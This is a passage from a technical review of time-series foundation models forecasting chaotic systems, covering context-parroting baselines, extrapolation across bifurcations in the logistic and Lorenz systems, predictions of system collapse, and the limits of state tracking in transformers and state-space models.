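On 54 unseen systems, with 2,000 steps of context, DynaMix scored better on $D_{\text{stsp}}$ and on the spectrum than Chronos, its successor Chronos-2, Panda, TimesFM and two other models. Its ten-step forecasts were about as good as the best of the others. Its scores got worse when Hemmer and Durstewitz replaced interval forcing with ordinary training, or when they trained it only on relatives of the Lorenz system.

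In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained another transformer on Panda's training data. Its layers merge neighbouring patches step by step and then split them again, so that some layers handle slow motion and others handle fast motion. It also receives a summary of the frequencies in the context, and its training penalises forecasts whose distribution of values is wrong. The table gives average scores on the 9,300 held-out systems, with 512 points of context. Lower scores are better.

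| Model | sMAPE, 128 steps | sMAPE, 512 steps | $D_{\text{stsp}}$ | Error in fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNexus | 68.9 | 100.3 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Panda | 69.6 | 102.3 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| Chronos, largest, retrained on chaos | 69.8 | 100.8 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| DynaMix | 70.4 | 103.0 | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| Chronos, largest | 82.7 | 103.0 | 11.7 | 0.22 |

The first four models are practically tied in the short run, since the uncertainty on the first two scores is about 3 points. ChaosNexus's main gain is in $D_{\text{stsp}}$. The distribution penalty mattered at least as much as the new layers. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty, the 128-step error rose to 80.7, compared with 74.2 when they removed patch merging.

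### Copying the closest past

*Context parroting*, by Zhang and Gilpin, turns what they had seen in Chronos into an algorithm with no training at all:

1. Take the last $D$ values of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out those that overlap the end, and find the closest.
3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, up to the end of the context.
4. If the forecast needs more steps, repeat the copied piece.

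For example, a context might contain seven values from the logistic map at $r = 4$: 0.300, 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 and 0.321. With $D = 1$, the closest earlier match to the last value is the first, 0.300, so the forecast repeats the values that followed it, starting with 0.840.

| Step ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied forecast | 0.840 | 0.538 | 0.994 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.321 |
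| True value | 0.872 | 0.448 | 0.989 | 0.043 | 0.166 | 0.554 |

Copying what followed a similar earlier state works as a forecast because a long series on an attractor keeps returning close to its earlier states. The forecast fails once chaos has amplified the initial difference between the present state and its match.

How close the best match is depends on the attractor's dimension. On an attractor of dimension $d$, the share of points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a given state is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$. Among $L$ past points, the expected number of matches that close is proportional to $L\varepsilon^d$, and the nearest one lies where this number is about 1:

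$$\varepsilon \propto L^{-1/d}$$

The one-step error should shrink at the same rate. On the Lorenz attractor, with $d$ just above 2, four times as much context halves the gap. Forecasting one Lyapunov time further needs a gap 2.7 times smaller, which takes about eight times as much context. *Context parroting* measured how fast the error fell on each of many chaotic systems, and the rates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the attractors' dimensions.

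The copying algorithm beat every foundation model in the study on the 135 systems, in both forecast error and $D_{\text{stsp}}$. The table shows the scores from 512 points of context with added noise, as a share of each series' standard deviation. The study sampled each system 30 times per Lyapunov time.

| Method | Valid prediction time, 0.1% noise | Valid prediction time, 10% noise | $D_{\text{stsp}}$, 0.1% noise |
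|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.17 | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

At 10% noise, the copying algorithm's lead over Chronos and TimesFM is about the size of the error bars, as one would expect of a method that relies on a single match. The algorithm also ranked in the top three on every measure for four harder data sets: a turbulent wake, heart recordings, a network of electronic circuits and a set of coupled oscillators. It uses about a millionth of the computation Chronos does.

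These scores weaken several earlier conclusions. Chronos's forecasts of unseen systems are no longer evidence that it has worked out their dynamics, since a program with no knowledge of dynamics forecasts better. The same applies to its realistic long forecasts. Liu, Boullé and colleagues reported that LLaMA-2 improved steadily with longer contexts, but the same improvement appears when a program only copies, so it is not evidence that the model learned principles.

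A language model could plausibly learn to copy because transformers trained on text develop attention circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. LLaMA-2 may have forecast the logistic map this way, but a matching error curve is only circumstantial evidence that it did.

### What the models do beyond copying

Durstewitz's group objects that copying can never reproduce chaos, because the copied piece eventually repeats and makes the forecast periodic. Hemmer and Durstewitz measured the largest Lyapunov exponent of long Lorenz forecasts and got 0.02 for Chronos and 0.96 for DynaMix, compared with 0.87 for the true series by the same method. The Chronos forecast's spectrum also had sharp peaks, while the true spectrum is broad.

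*Context parroting* replies that a sufficiently long copied piece contains stretches in which neighbouring states separate at the true rate, so a Lyapunov exponent estimated from a finite series can come out positive. In the paper's own runs of nearly 9,500 steps from 512 points of context, copying ranked the systems better than DynaMix by fractal dimension (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.52) but worse by Lyapunov exponent (0.34 against 0.47).

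The two groups also tested under different conditions. *Context parroting* had every model forecast one variable at a time, so DynaMix could not use several variables together. Hemmer and Durstewitz supplied all the variables, which Chronos has to forecast separately, with nothing to keep the forecasts consistent with one another. When they gave the models only one variable of the Lorenz system, DynaMix and Chronos tied at a $D_{\text{stsp}}$ of 0.02 and a forecast error of 0.39, though DynaMix still did modestly better on the spectrum.

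A later paper from the same group narrows the gap further. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix piece by piece and found that most of it was unnecessary. What remained, which they call DynaBase, has two adjustable numbers, and a natural consistency condition reduces them to one:

$$z_{t+1} = c_{\tau+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau)$$

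Here $c_\tau$ is the context point nearest to the present state $z_t$, and $c_{\tau+1}$ is the point that followed it. The forecast follows the context at an offset, which is multiplied by $\alpha$ at each step. With $\alpha = 0$ the offset vanishes and the rule becomes context parroting. With $\alpha$ slightly above 1, two nearby states that share a nearest context point move apart until one of them is closer to another context point, and its forecast then switches to a different part of the context. For a Lorenz series sampled every 0.01 time units, an $\alpha$ of about 1.009 would make nearby states separate at the right rate.

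This reply implies that DynaMix's long-run success needs little more than looking up the nearest past state and what came after it, plus one number for how fast errors grow. This still differs from parroting, because DynaBase looks up a new neighbour at every step and can be chaotic. Fitting its $\alpha$ and companion parameter to one-step errors often gave plain copying, while choosing them by $D_{\text{stsp}}$ gave chaotic forecasts for chaotic systems.

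Bao and colleagues found evidence of a different extension of parroting, in which the model pools all the similar moments it has seen instead of using only one. They trained their small transformer on a single system and tested it on forecasting another. From its predictions they built a table of how likely the model is to move from each short pattern of values to the next, and compared it with the true system's table. The main rates at which the starting state's influence fades were close in the two tables. The error in the model's long-run distribution fell in proportion to one over the context length, the rate expected from counting the transitions in the context. Such a model still cannot learn transitions that the context doesn't contain.

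The clearest sign that models do more than retrieve comes from the 9,300 held-out systems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested the copying algorithm, and its 128-step sMAPE was 92.1, far worse than the 69 to 70 of the models trained on chaos and also worse than that of the largest Chronos. But copying had the smallest error in fractal dimension (0.11), so it again reproduced the attractor's shape well.

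Its forecasts are probably poor because these systems combine two chaotic ones, which tends to raise the dimension of the attractor. By the formula above, the best match among 512 points is about a twentieth of the attractor's width away when $d = 2$, but about a fifth when $d = 4$. ChaosNexus, Panda and DynaMix must get their advantage in another way, either by interpolating between past states or by using patterns in how such systems usually move. The effect of training on more systems suggests that Panda and ChaosNexus have learned some of these patterns.

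Chronos also beats copying when the context is short, which *Context parroting* attributes to its skill at continuing a local trend. But it does not always continue the trend. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested Chronos on a wave that grows and then shrinks. The small waves at the end resemble those at the beginning, which were followed by larger ones, so Chronos copied the earlier growth and forecast poorly. Chronos-Bolt, which reads continuous values instead of tokens, relied more on the recent past and did much better.

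### Tests that separate inference from retrieval

Any three pairs of neighbouring values determine a parabola exactly. A model that fitted a parabola to the seven-value logistic series would forecast 0.872 for the next value, while copying gives 0.840. Short, clean contexts from a map whose parameter changes from one series to the next are a good test, because there is almost nothing for copying to match but there are enough values to infer the rule.

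The same idea works for longer contexts if the tester plots error against context length. On clean data, a model that finds the rule should improve abruptly once it has enough values, whereas one that looks up similar past values improves gradually, and more slowly the higher the dimension $d$ of the attractor. Testing on Lorenz-96 with a growing number of variables would show whether a model's rate of improvement follows $1/d$. Noise makes the two kinds of model harder to tell apart, because estimates of the rule's parameters then also improve only gradually.

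A tester can also slightly change the last value of the context. If 0.321 becomes 0.331, the true next value rises by 0.014, but the copied forecast stays the same because 0.300 is still the closest match. DynaBase's forecast does change, but it uses a single $\alpha$ for every state, while the slope of the logistic map at $r = 4$ ranges from 4 to $-4$. Older forecasting methods that fit a straight line through several past neighbours would pass this test without knowing the equation. Passing therefore rules out pure copying but doesn't show whether the model has a rule for the whole system.

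To test whether a model has inferred a system's rule, researchers have to start the forecast from a state outside the context. Hemmer and Durstewitz did this with the Selkov system, which has a limit cycle, and DynaMix produced plausible paths. Reaching the cycle is weak evidence that the model has inferred the rule, because a method that moves towards the nearest context point also gets there. The path from the starting state to the cycle is more informative, since only the system's rule determines it.

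In a driven system such as the Duffing oscillator, a tester can keep the context the same and change the driving force that follows. A model that forecasts by copying a similar earlier stretch of the context would give the same forecast for every force, unless it also takes the force into account when choosing what to copy. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) uses counterfactual inputs to test how well foundation models identify a system from its context. It finds this ability weakened and repairs it with further training on simulated driven systems.

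## Can a model predict behaviour it was never shown?

Sometimes it can. In one 2026 study, small networks trained only on logistic-map series that settle to a constant generated period doubling and chaos at parameter values outside their training range. In another, transformers trained on chaotic systems kept oscillating at parameter values where the real system collapses, while reservoir computers predicted the collapse. Both studies gave their models the full state of the system and the value of its parameter, so they test whether a model has learned how the rule changes with the parameter, not whether it has memory.

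### Why a bifurcation is harder than a new starting point

A bifurcation is a parameter value at which a system's long-run behaviour changes in kind. The logistic map has one at $r = 3$. At $r = 2.95$ every series settles at 0.661, and at 3.05 it ends up alternating between 0.59 and 0.74. The map's parabolas at these two values differ in height by only 0.025, so a model with a small one-step error can still be wrong about whether a series will settle or alternate.

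A new starting point is much easier for a model to handle when the system has only one attractor. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that every trajectory of such a system ends up with the same long-run statistics, so one long series is enough to learn them. If a system has several attractors, a model that saw only trajectories leading to one of them has no data about the others. Göring and colleagues prove that a general-purpose network without built-in assumptions will generally fail on the unseen ones, because many rules fit the observed region equally well but differ elsewhere.

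The same problem arises when a parameter crosses a bifurcation. Copying a similar past moment explains much of what pretrained models do on unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't help here because no training series shows the new behaviour.

### Period doubling from a model that saw only fixed points

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a transformer with 8,304 weights trained on the logistic map, with $r$ drawn at random between 2 and 3. Every such series settles at $1 - 1/r$. The training series averaged about 5.5 steps and started anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99. The model received $r$ and each past value as separate tokens. After training, it generated series at values of $r$ up to 4, with only $r$ and its own latest output as input.

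Above $r = 3$ its output doubled in period again and again, and the researchers verified seven doublings, up to a cycle of 128 steps. They also compared the spacing of the doublings with a known constant. If the $n$-th doubling happens at $r_n$, the ratio of successive gaps is

$$\delta_n = \frac{r_n - r_{n-1}}{r_{n+1} - r_n}$$

The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that this ratio approaches 4.6692 for a whole class of maps. Applying the logistic map twice gives a curve whose middle looks like a small upside-down copy of the original parabola. As $r$ rises, the small copy goes through the same changes as the whole curve did, but over a range of $r$ about 4.67 times narrower. The middle of the small copy contains an even smaller copy. The factor depends on how the top of the curve bends, so it is the same for every smooth one-humped map with a parabola-shaped top.

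| | True map | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.0000 | 2.9692 |
| Second doubling | 3.4495 | 3.3927 |
| Third doubling | 3.5441 | 3.4849 |
| Seventh doubling | 3.5699 | 3.5103 |
| Last ratio of gaps | 4.6691 | 4.6687 |

The ratio is almost exact, but every threshold is too low, and the first doubling falls inside the training range. At $r = 2.969$ a small deviation from the true fixed point shrinks by only 3% per step, so an error of 0.03 in the slope of the learned curve is enough to start the oscillation early. The last threshold is 0.06 too low, about 300 times the width of the interval in which the true map has a 64-step cycle. At $r = 3.55$ the true series repeats every eight steps, but the model is already well past the end of its cascade. At $r = 3.9$, where the true map is chaotic, the fully trained model settles into a three-step cycle.

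These figures come from one training run. A second run's thresholds were up to 0.036 too high, and a third's were up to 0.02 too low. An older recurrent network, described in *Inferring the dynamics of oscillatory systems using recurrent neural networks* (2019), had similar faults. Its period doubled at shifted parameter values outside the training range, and it missed a period-three window.

*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for such shifts. In many textbook systems the parameter acts on one or two terms of the rule. In a network it can act on everything, and data from a narrow range cannot rule out all the extra effects. These effects grow in proportion to the distance from the training range, and can move a bifurcation or create a false one. The logistic transformer fits this account. The true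 map is linear in $r$, but the learned one curves slightly, and its rate of change with $r$ is wrong by about a fifth. Trede and colleagues improve extrapolation by adding a penalty that confines the parameter's influence to a few weights, and by letting the position of a resting point change separately from its stability.

### How much the Feigenbaum ratio proves

A network built from smooth functions will usually learn a hump with a parabola-like top. If the hump also rises steadily with $r$, a period-doubling cascade with a ratio near 4.669 follows, whatever the exact equation. As the study notes, the ratio therefore identifies a class of maps, not the logistic map specifically. The study tested this with a family whose peak is much flatter, $f(x) = 1 - \mu|x|^4$, for which the ratio should approach 7.28. The same transformer still learned a parabola-like peak and produced only one verified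 doubling.

The location of the thresholds is a better test, and simpler models do as well or better on it. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, over three training runs, between the model's long-run values and the true ones for $r$ above 3.

| Model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Transformer, one past value | 0.028 |
| Transformer, four past values | 0.034 |
| Transformer, up to 255 past values | 0.130 |
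| Feed-forward network, current value only | 0.023 |
| Polynomial in $r$ and $x$ | 0.002 |

The feed-forward network, which has 8,577 weights, also produced seven doublings, with a ratio of 4.6683 and the seventh at 3.586. The polynomial can express the logistic map exactly, and its error is no larger than the difference between two samples from the true map. Extra past values did not help the transformer, since the present value and $r$ already determine the next. The run with 255 values far exceeded the longest training series, about 22 steps, so it mostly measures how badly the model handles unfamiliar lengths.

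The one-step rule also changes smoothly between fixed points and chaos, although the long-run behaviour changes abruptly. The training series start from all over the interval, so together they trace the entire parabola for every $r$ between 2 and 3. To predict the chaotic series, the model has to learn that the parabola's height is $r/4$ and extend this linear relation from 0.75 at $r = 3$ to 1 at $r = 4$.

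Tan (2019), in *Simulating extrapolated dynamics with parameterization networks*, made the same point about an earlier version of the experiment, calling the results "a lot less fantastical than they appear to be". Tan's small recurrent network never received $r$. It computed a summary of the first two values, which together determine $r$, and reused it at every later step. Trained on $r$ up to 3.4, the network became chaotic at 3.5685, compared with 3.56995 for the true map. This match is far closer than the transformer's, and the task does need a little memory. But the training range already included two-step cycles, and Tan chose the network's settings by their forecasts at $r = 3.56$, outside that range.

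Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the transformer's one-step error at unseen values of $r$ fell by more than three quarters, while the distance between its long-run values and the true ones almost tripled. Stopping training at the lowest one-step error would therefore not have produced the best model of the cascade.

### Where the parameter enters the prediction

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* uses two interventions to test whether the cascade depends on what the model learned about $r$. The first shuffled the values of $r$ among the training series, so that the labels were unrelated to the motion. None of the three models trained this way produced any doublings, so the architecture does not generate cascades by itself. When the label is meaningless and only one value is visible, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average parabola, $r = 2.5$, which settles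 at 0.6 whatever the label.

In the second, they kept the past values fixed and computed the model's prediction twice, once with $r$ and once with $r + 0.25$. They then took the output of one attention layer from the second computation and put it into the first. If $\hat y$ is the original prediction, $\hat y'$ the one for the higher parameter and $\tilde y$ the result of the swap, the score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (\tilde y - \hat y')^2}{\text{mean of } (\hat y - \hat y')^2}$$

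A score of 1 means the swap carried over the full effect of the new parameter. In the main run, the second layer scored above 0.99999 and the first layer 0.0002. In another run, the first layer scored 0.52 and the second 0.13, so where $r$ takes effect varies with the random starting weights. Blocking the second layer's attention to $r$ throughout a free run of the main model removed the doublings and raised the distance from the true values from 0.035 to 0.61.

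The parameter token can affect the state token only through attention, because the other layers of a transformer process each token separately. The swap was very unlikely to find that $r$ has no route to the state token, but it does identify which attention layer provides that route.

### The Lorenz system

For the Lorenz equations, a larger transformer with about 526,000 weights was trained on 2,048 trajectories that all end at a resting point. Both $\rho$ and $\sigma$ varied, and the model received them along with all three state variables. It was then tested on 625 parameter pairs, with $\rho$ from 10 to 50 and $\sigma$ from 5 to 20. It correctly predicted whether the motion stops in 593 of them, and it reproduced the switching between wings in 362 of the 375 cases where the true system switches. At $\rho = 28$ and $\sigma = 10$, its largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.04, compared with 0.90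 for the true system. The sign of the exponent was correct at all ten pairs checked.

"Without seeing chaos" is a generous description of this training set. For $\rho$ between about 13.9 and 24.1 (at $\sigma = 10$), a Lorenz trajectory can wander irregularly between the wings before it settles, and the training data kept these start-up phases. A control experiment with $\sigma$ fixed at 10 varied the training range and tested at $\rho = 28$ and 32:

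| Training range of $\rho$ | Test runs that kept switching wings |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 of 8 |
| 1 to 13.9 | 0 of 8 |
| 13.9 to 24.1 | 8 of 8 |

Either the last range's temporary chaos or its closeness to the test values made the difference. *Teaching Recurrent Neural Networks to Modify Chaotic Memories by Example* (2020) had already reported a similar result. Its reservoir computer was trained on four trajectories that settle at a resting point, at $\rho$ = 21, 22, 23 and 24, and then generated a Lorenz-shaped attractor at higher values of $\rho$.

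The researchers chose the displayed region and model after seeing results over a wider area, with $\rho$ up to 409. The model did much worse over that wider area, identifying 9 of the 358 parameter pairs with a period-two cycle, 3 of 139 with period four and none of 22 with period eight. The best of the three other models identified 149 of the period-two cases and none of the period-eight ones.

Another test used the generalized Hopf equations, which can produce a limit cycle (a repeating loop). The model was trained only on trajectories that spiral in to a resting point. At nine other parameter pairs, it correctly settled on a point or a loop, and where both exist, it reached the right one from each starting state. It misplaced the boundary where the resting point becomes unstable by up to 0.056, on an axis the researchers tested from −0.5 to 0.5.

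### Transformers that missed a collapse

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested a different kind of bifurcation, the boundary crisis, in which a chaotic attractor disappears. The logistic map has one at $r = 4$. Just above 4, the top of the map's parabola is higher than 1. A value that lands close enough to 0.5 jumps above 1, becomes negative at the next step and then goes to minus infinity. At $r = 4.0001$ the escape takes about 300 steps on average, and until then the series looks like ordinary chaos.

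The reservoir computer they used comes from *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse* (Kong, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which gives every unit the system's parameter $p$ as an extra input. It does this by adding the term $W_p(p + p_0)$ inside the tanh of the usual reservoir update, where the weights $W_p$ are random and fixed. A search chooses the scale of these weights and the offset $p_0$ along with the other settings. The network is trained on time series from a few parameter values in the safe range. The researcher then enters a new value of $p$ and lets the network run.

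Zhai and colleagues also gave their transformer the full state and the parameter as inputs. They trained both kinds of model on each system at three parameter values where it is chaotic, then raised the parameter step by step until the free run collapsed. The systems were a food chain of three species, a power grid, the Ikeda map (a model of light in an optical cavity) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

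| System | Last training value | True threshold | Transformer: runs that collapse, average threshold | Reservoir: runs that collapse, average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99 | 0.99976 | 38%, 1.150 | 100%, 0.99986 |
| Power grid | 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 0.1%, 3.026 | 100%, 2.98983 |
| Ikeda map | 0.97 | 1.0027 | 0% | 100%, 1.0073 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 198 | 200.04 | 30%, 200.33 | 94%, 200.16 |

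Zhai and colleagues write that transformers never predicted a collapse, but their own figures contradict this. Still, in the food chain, the transformer's predicted collapse threshold is 16 times as far beyond the last training value as the true threshold. Training on 21 to 31 parameter values instead of three did not help, and neither did changing the model size. Panda and Chronos-2, used without further training, also failed.

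Kong and colleagues found that a single reservoir can misplace the threshold badly, but the average over many is accurate. Across 1,000 reservoirs, estimates for the Ikeda map averaged 1.00 with a spread of 0.01, about a third of the distance from the last training value to the threshold. The errors grew as the training values moved further from the threshold.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* | Zhai and colleagues |
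|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation | start of cycles and chaos | end of chaos in a collapse |
| State visible | all of it | all of it |
| Parameter | separate token | extra number in every input |
| Training series | many short ones from random starts | long ones on the chaotic attractor |
| Past values used in a free run | 1, 4 or 255 | up to 512 |
| Transformer weights | 8,304 (logistic map) | about 5 million |
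| Dropout | none | 20% |

Zhai and colleagues blame the transformer's architecture. They argue that a reservoir is itself a dynamical system whose motion shifts smoothly with the parameter, whereas a transformer is a fixed function of a window and has no internal state that could lose its stability. The logistic-map results count against this, because a feed-forward network reproduced the cascade and it has no internal state either. Any model that runs on its own output is a dynamical system, with the window as its state.

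Difficulty in learning the parameter's role doesn't explain the failure either. The Ikeda map adds the parameter to the next value, so a model that had learned the rule as "some function of the state, plus the parameter" would have extrapolated exactly. Yet the transformer never collapsed there.

The long window is a more likely cause. A model that takes hundreds of past states as input can infer how the system moves from those states, so it can fit the training data with little use of the parameter. In a free run beyond the threshold, it then continues the kind of motion in its window. The logistic transformer had to rely on the parameter, because its training series were only a few steps long.

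Zhai and colleagues' transformer had also learned the safe range less well than the reservoir, with forecast errors there 4 to 13 times as large. In the power grid, the threshold was only 0.00005 beyond the last training value, so even a small error could matter. They list noise of 0.05 during training. If that noise also reached the parameter input, and the input was not rescaled, it was 500 times the spread of the power grid's training values.

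The training data may also matter. A long series on a chaotic attractor contains little information about states off the attractor, and a crisis depends on what happens at the attractor's edge. But the reservoirs learned from the same kind of series, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

The simplest way to separate these possibilities is to rerun Zhai and colleagues' transformer with a window of one state, which is enough for all four systems because the full state is visible. Collapses should appear near the true thresholds if the window caused the model to miss them, but should stay missing at every window length if the architecture did. Replacing the long series with short ones from random starts would similarly test the role of the data.

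The logistic map could also be used to compare reservoirs and transformers, because it has both kinds of bifurcation. Sisodia and Jalan (2025), in *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction*, trained a 400-unit reservoir on it at $r$ = 3.92, 3.93, 3.94 and 3.95, and the reservoir's chaos ended at 3.9985, close to the true value of 4. Plotting each output against the next gave a parabola, so the reservoir had learned the same curve as the transformer did from lower values of $r$. With training values spaced more widely, from 3.8 to 3.95, the reservoir still collapsed, but into a different final state. The 8,304-weight transformer has not been tested this way, and currently can't be, because its free runs clip every output to the interval from 0 to 1, which prevents any escape. Training it on Sisodia and Jalan's four values without the clipping, and training their reservoir on $r$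 between 2 and 3, would compare the two architectures on both transitions with the same data.

Researchers running such tests should score each kind of behaviour separately. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (2026) does this for the Lorenz system and two others, splitting the range beyond the training data into fixed points, limit cycles and chaos. For each kind, it reports how long the forecast tracks the true series and what share of free runs stay within bounds.

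## Do the results carry over to other kinds of state tracking?

The results carry over only partly. A model that follows a chaotic series usually receives new evidence about the state at every step, so it can forget old inputs and lose very little accuracy. In many other tracking tasks, such as following a chess game from its moves, the model receives only the changes to the state, and forgetting one change can make every later answer wrong. Researchers study simplified versions of these tasks, using bit strings and shuffled objects, and the architectures rank differently on them than on chaotic data.

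### Readings of a state and changes to a state

In the parity task, a model reads a string of bits and reports whether the number of ones is odd. The state is a single bit, and each 1 in the input flips it:

$$s_n = (s_{n-1} + x_n) \bmod 2$$

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1. Changing the first bit to 0 makes it 0, 0, 1, 0, so every answer changes. A model that has the last 1,000 bits but has lost the first can predict the parity no better than chance.

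In the permutation task, the inputs are shuffles and the state is the current order of the objects. The order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the first two of three cups A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, while doing the same swaps in reverse order gives C, A, B. The usual version uses the 120 possible shuffles of five objects, a set called $S_5$.

In tasks such as parity, each input changes the state, while each input in an observed Lorenz series is a reading of the state. Chaos limits how long a reading stays useful, so a model that erased everything older than 100 steps would lose almost nothing on a noisy Lorenz series sampled every 0.05 time units. The same model would do no better than chance on parity strings longer than 100 bits. A good score on observed Lorenz data therefore doesn't show that a model can carry a state forward without new readings.

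### How much data the discrete tasks take

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how many training sequences a model needs to learn such a task (*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*). Their main task was adding numbers modulo $m$, which is parity when $m = 2$. They varied $m$ from 2 to 100 and the maximum sequence length from 5 to 30, and tested on new sequences of the same lengths as in training. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded.

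The experiments compared three kinds of supervision. The model learned from the final answer only, from all the running totals written out after the input (chain of thought), or from the running total at each input position (aligned chain of thought). The table gives the number of sequences needed when training mixes all lengths up to the maximum.

| Model | Supervision | Parity, up to 10 bits | Parity, up to 30 bits | Modulo 5, up to 5 numbers | Modulo 5, up to 20 numbers |
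|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | final answer | 549 | not learned | 2,600 | not learned |
| Transformer | totals after the input | 198 | 1,000 | 148 | 1,700 |
| Transformer | total at each input | 313 | 11,700 | 671 | 2,000,000 |
| LSTM | final answer | 21 | 54 | 387 | not learned |
| LSTM | totals after the input | 692 | 37,100 | 2,000 | 68,100 |
| LSTM | total at each input | 4 | 2 | 153 | 80 |

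Based on their listed settings, the transformer and the LSTM each have about 4.7 million weights, so size doesn't explain the gap. Two sequences can be enough for the LSTM because parity has only four rules, one for each pair of state and input bit, and two long sequences with a label at every step contain many examples of each rule.

The transformer does best when it writes out the totals after reading the whole input, because it can then read its previous total and add one number to it. Writing the totals out makes the state visible, much as full observation does in the Lorenz task. The LSTM does worse in this format because it must store the whole input before it starts writing. That takes about 70 bits for 30 numbers modulo 5, while the running total takes less than three.

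Models also need more data as the number of states grows. With a label at each input and lengths up to 10, the transformer needed 313 sequences for parity and 190,900 for addition modulo 20. The LSTM needed 4 and 934, respectively.

The transformer's main difficulty is mixed lengths. When every sequence had exactly 30 numbers and $m$ was 100, it needed only 1,600 sequences with written-out totals, while the LSTM needed 23,700 with its preferred supervision. To measure how well a model reuses what it learns at one length, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

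$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

$N_n$ is the number of sequences needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ together. A model that learns one update rule and reuses it should score well above 1, as the LSTM did with the supervision that suited it best. The transformer with written-out totals scored 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate models for each length needed in total. Part of the reason may be that the distance between a total and the input number it depends on changes with sequence length.

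On sequences twice as long as any in training, no transformer scored above 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM trained with a label at each input scored perfectly for every modulus up to 20. When it was trained only on final answers, its results were erratic. It scored 1.00 at double length after training on parity strings of up to 20 bits, but 0.02 after training on strings of up to 30 bits. Shuffles of five objects gave the same pattern of sharing, as did transformers with newer position encodings.

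These models are small and trained from scratch, and the researchers tuned only the learning rate. One success in 15 attempts also gives little information about reliability. The comparison is still fairer to transformers than earlier ones, which mostly tested lengths outside the training range.

### What a fixed number of layers can track

Theory explains some of these difficulties. A transformer with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of rounds of computation, however long the input. Circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple gates can compute, describes such limits by sorting problems into classes. *M²RNN* (2026) defines the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ as the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can decide. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1.

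Parity is in this class. One layer of threshold gates can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, which gives the count, and a few more layers determine whether the count is odd. Since a fixed-depth solution exists, the transformer's trouble with parity is a failure of learning.

Some shuffles also allow a shortcut of this kind. Suppose three objects sit on a ring and each move either rotates the ring by one place or mirrors it. A model can first count the mirrorings before each rotation, then add up the rotations, counting a rotation backwards if an odd number of mirrorings came before it. These two rounds are enough for a sequence of any length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that constant-depth shortcuts exist for every "solvable" group of moves, roughly one that breaks down into layers of counting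 in which order doesn't matter.

The shuffles of five objects don't break down this way. The obvious method is to combine them in pairs, as computers do with the matrices of a linear recurrence, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ shuffles. The class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ consists of the problems that circuits with logarithmic depth, polynomial size and two-input gates can solve. David Barrington showed in 1989 that the five-object task is complete for this class, so a constant-depth threshold circuit for it would make $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ equal. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they are right, a fixed-depth transformer whose numbers have a logarithmic number of digits can't track five shuffled objects over arbitrarily long inputs.

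The conditional limit also covers many state-space models. A recurrence with a fixed matrix produces a weighted sum of its inputs. In Mamba the weights depend on the input, but each number in the hidden state has its own multiplier, and the order of the multipliers doesn't affect their product. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the limit to models whose numbers have polynomially many digits, provided that the depth is constant.

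The theorem is about arbitrarily long inputs, so it explains only part of how trained models behave. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of $S_5$ strings of length 40 right, even though training included strings of that length. Combining 40 shuffles in pairs takes six rounds, so six layers were enough in principle, but the six-layer model did not learn the method.

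### Changes that lift some of the limits

A state-space model can track shuffles if its transition matrix depends on the input and mixes the hidden numbers. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a version with the update

$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}$$

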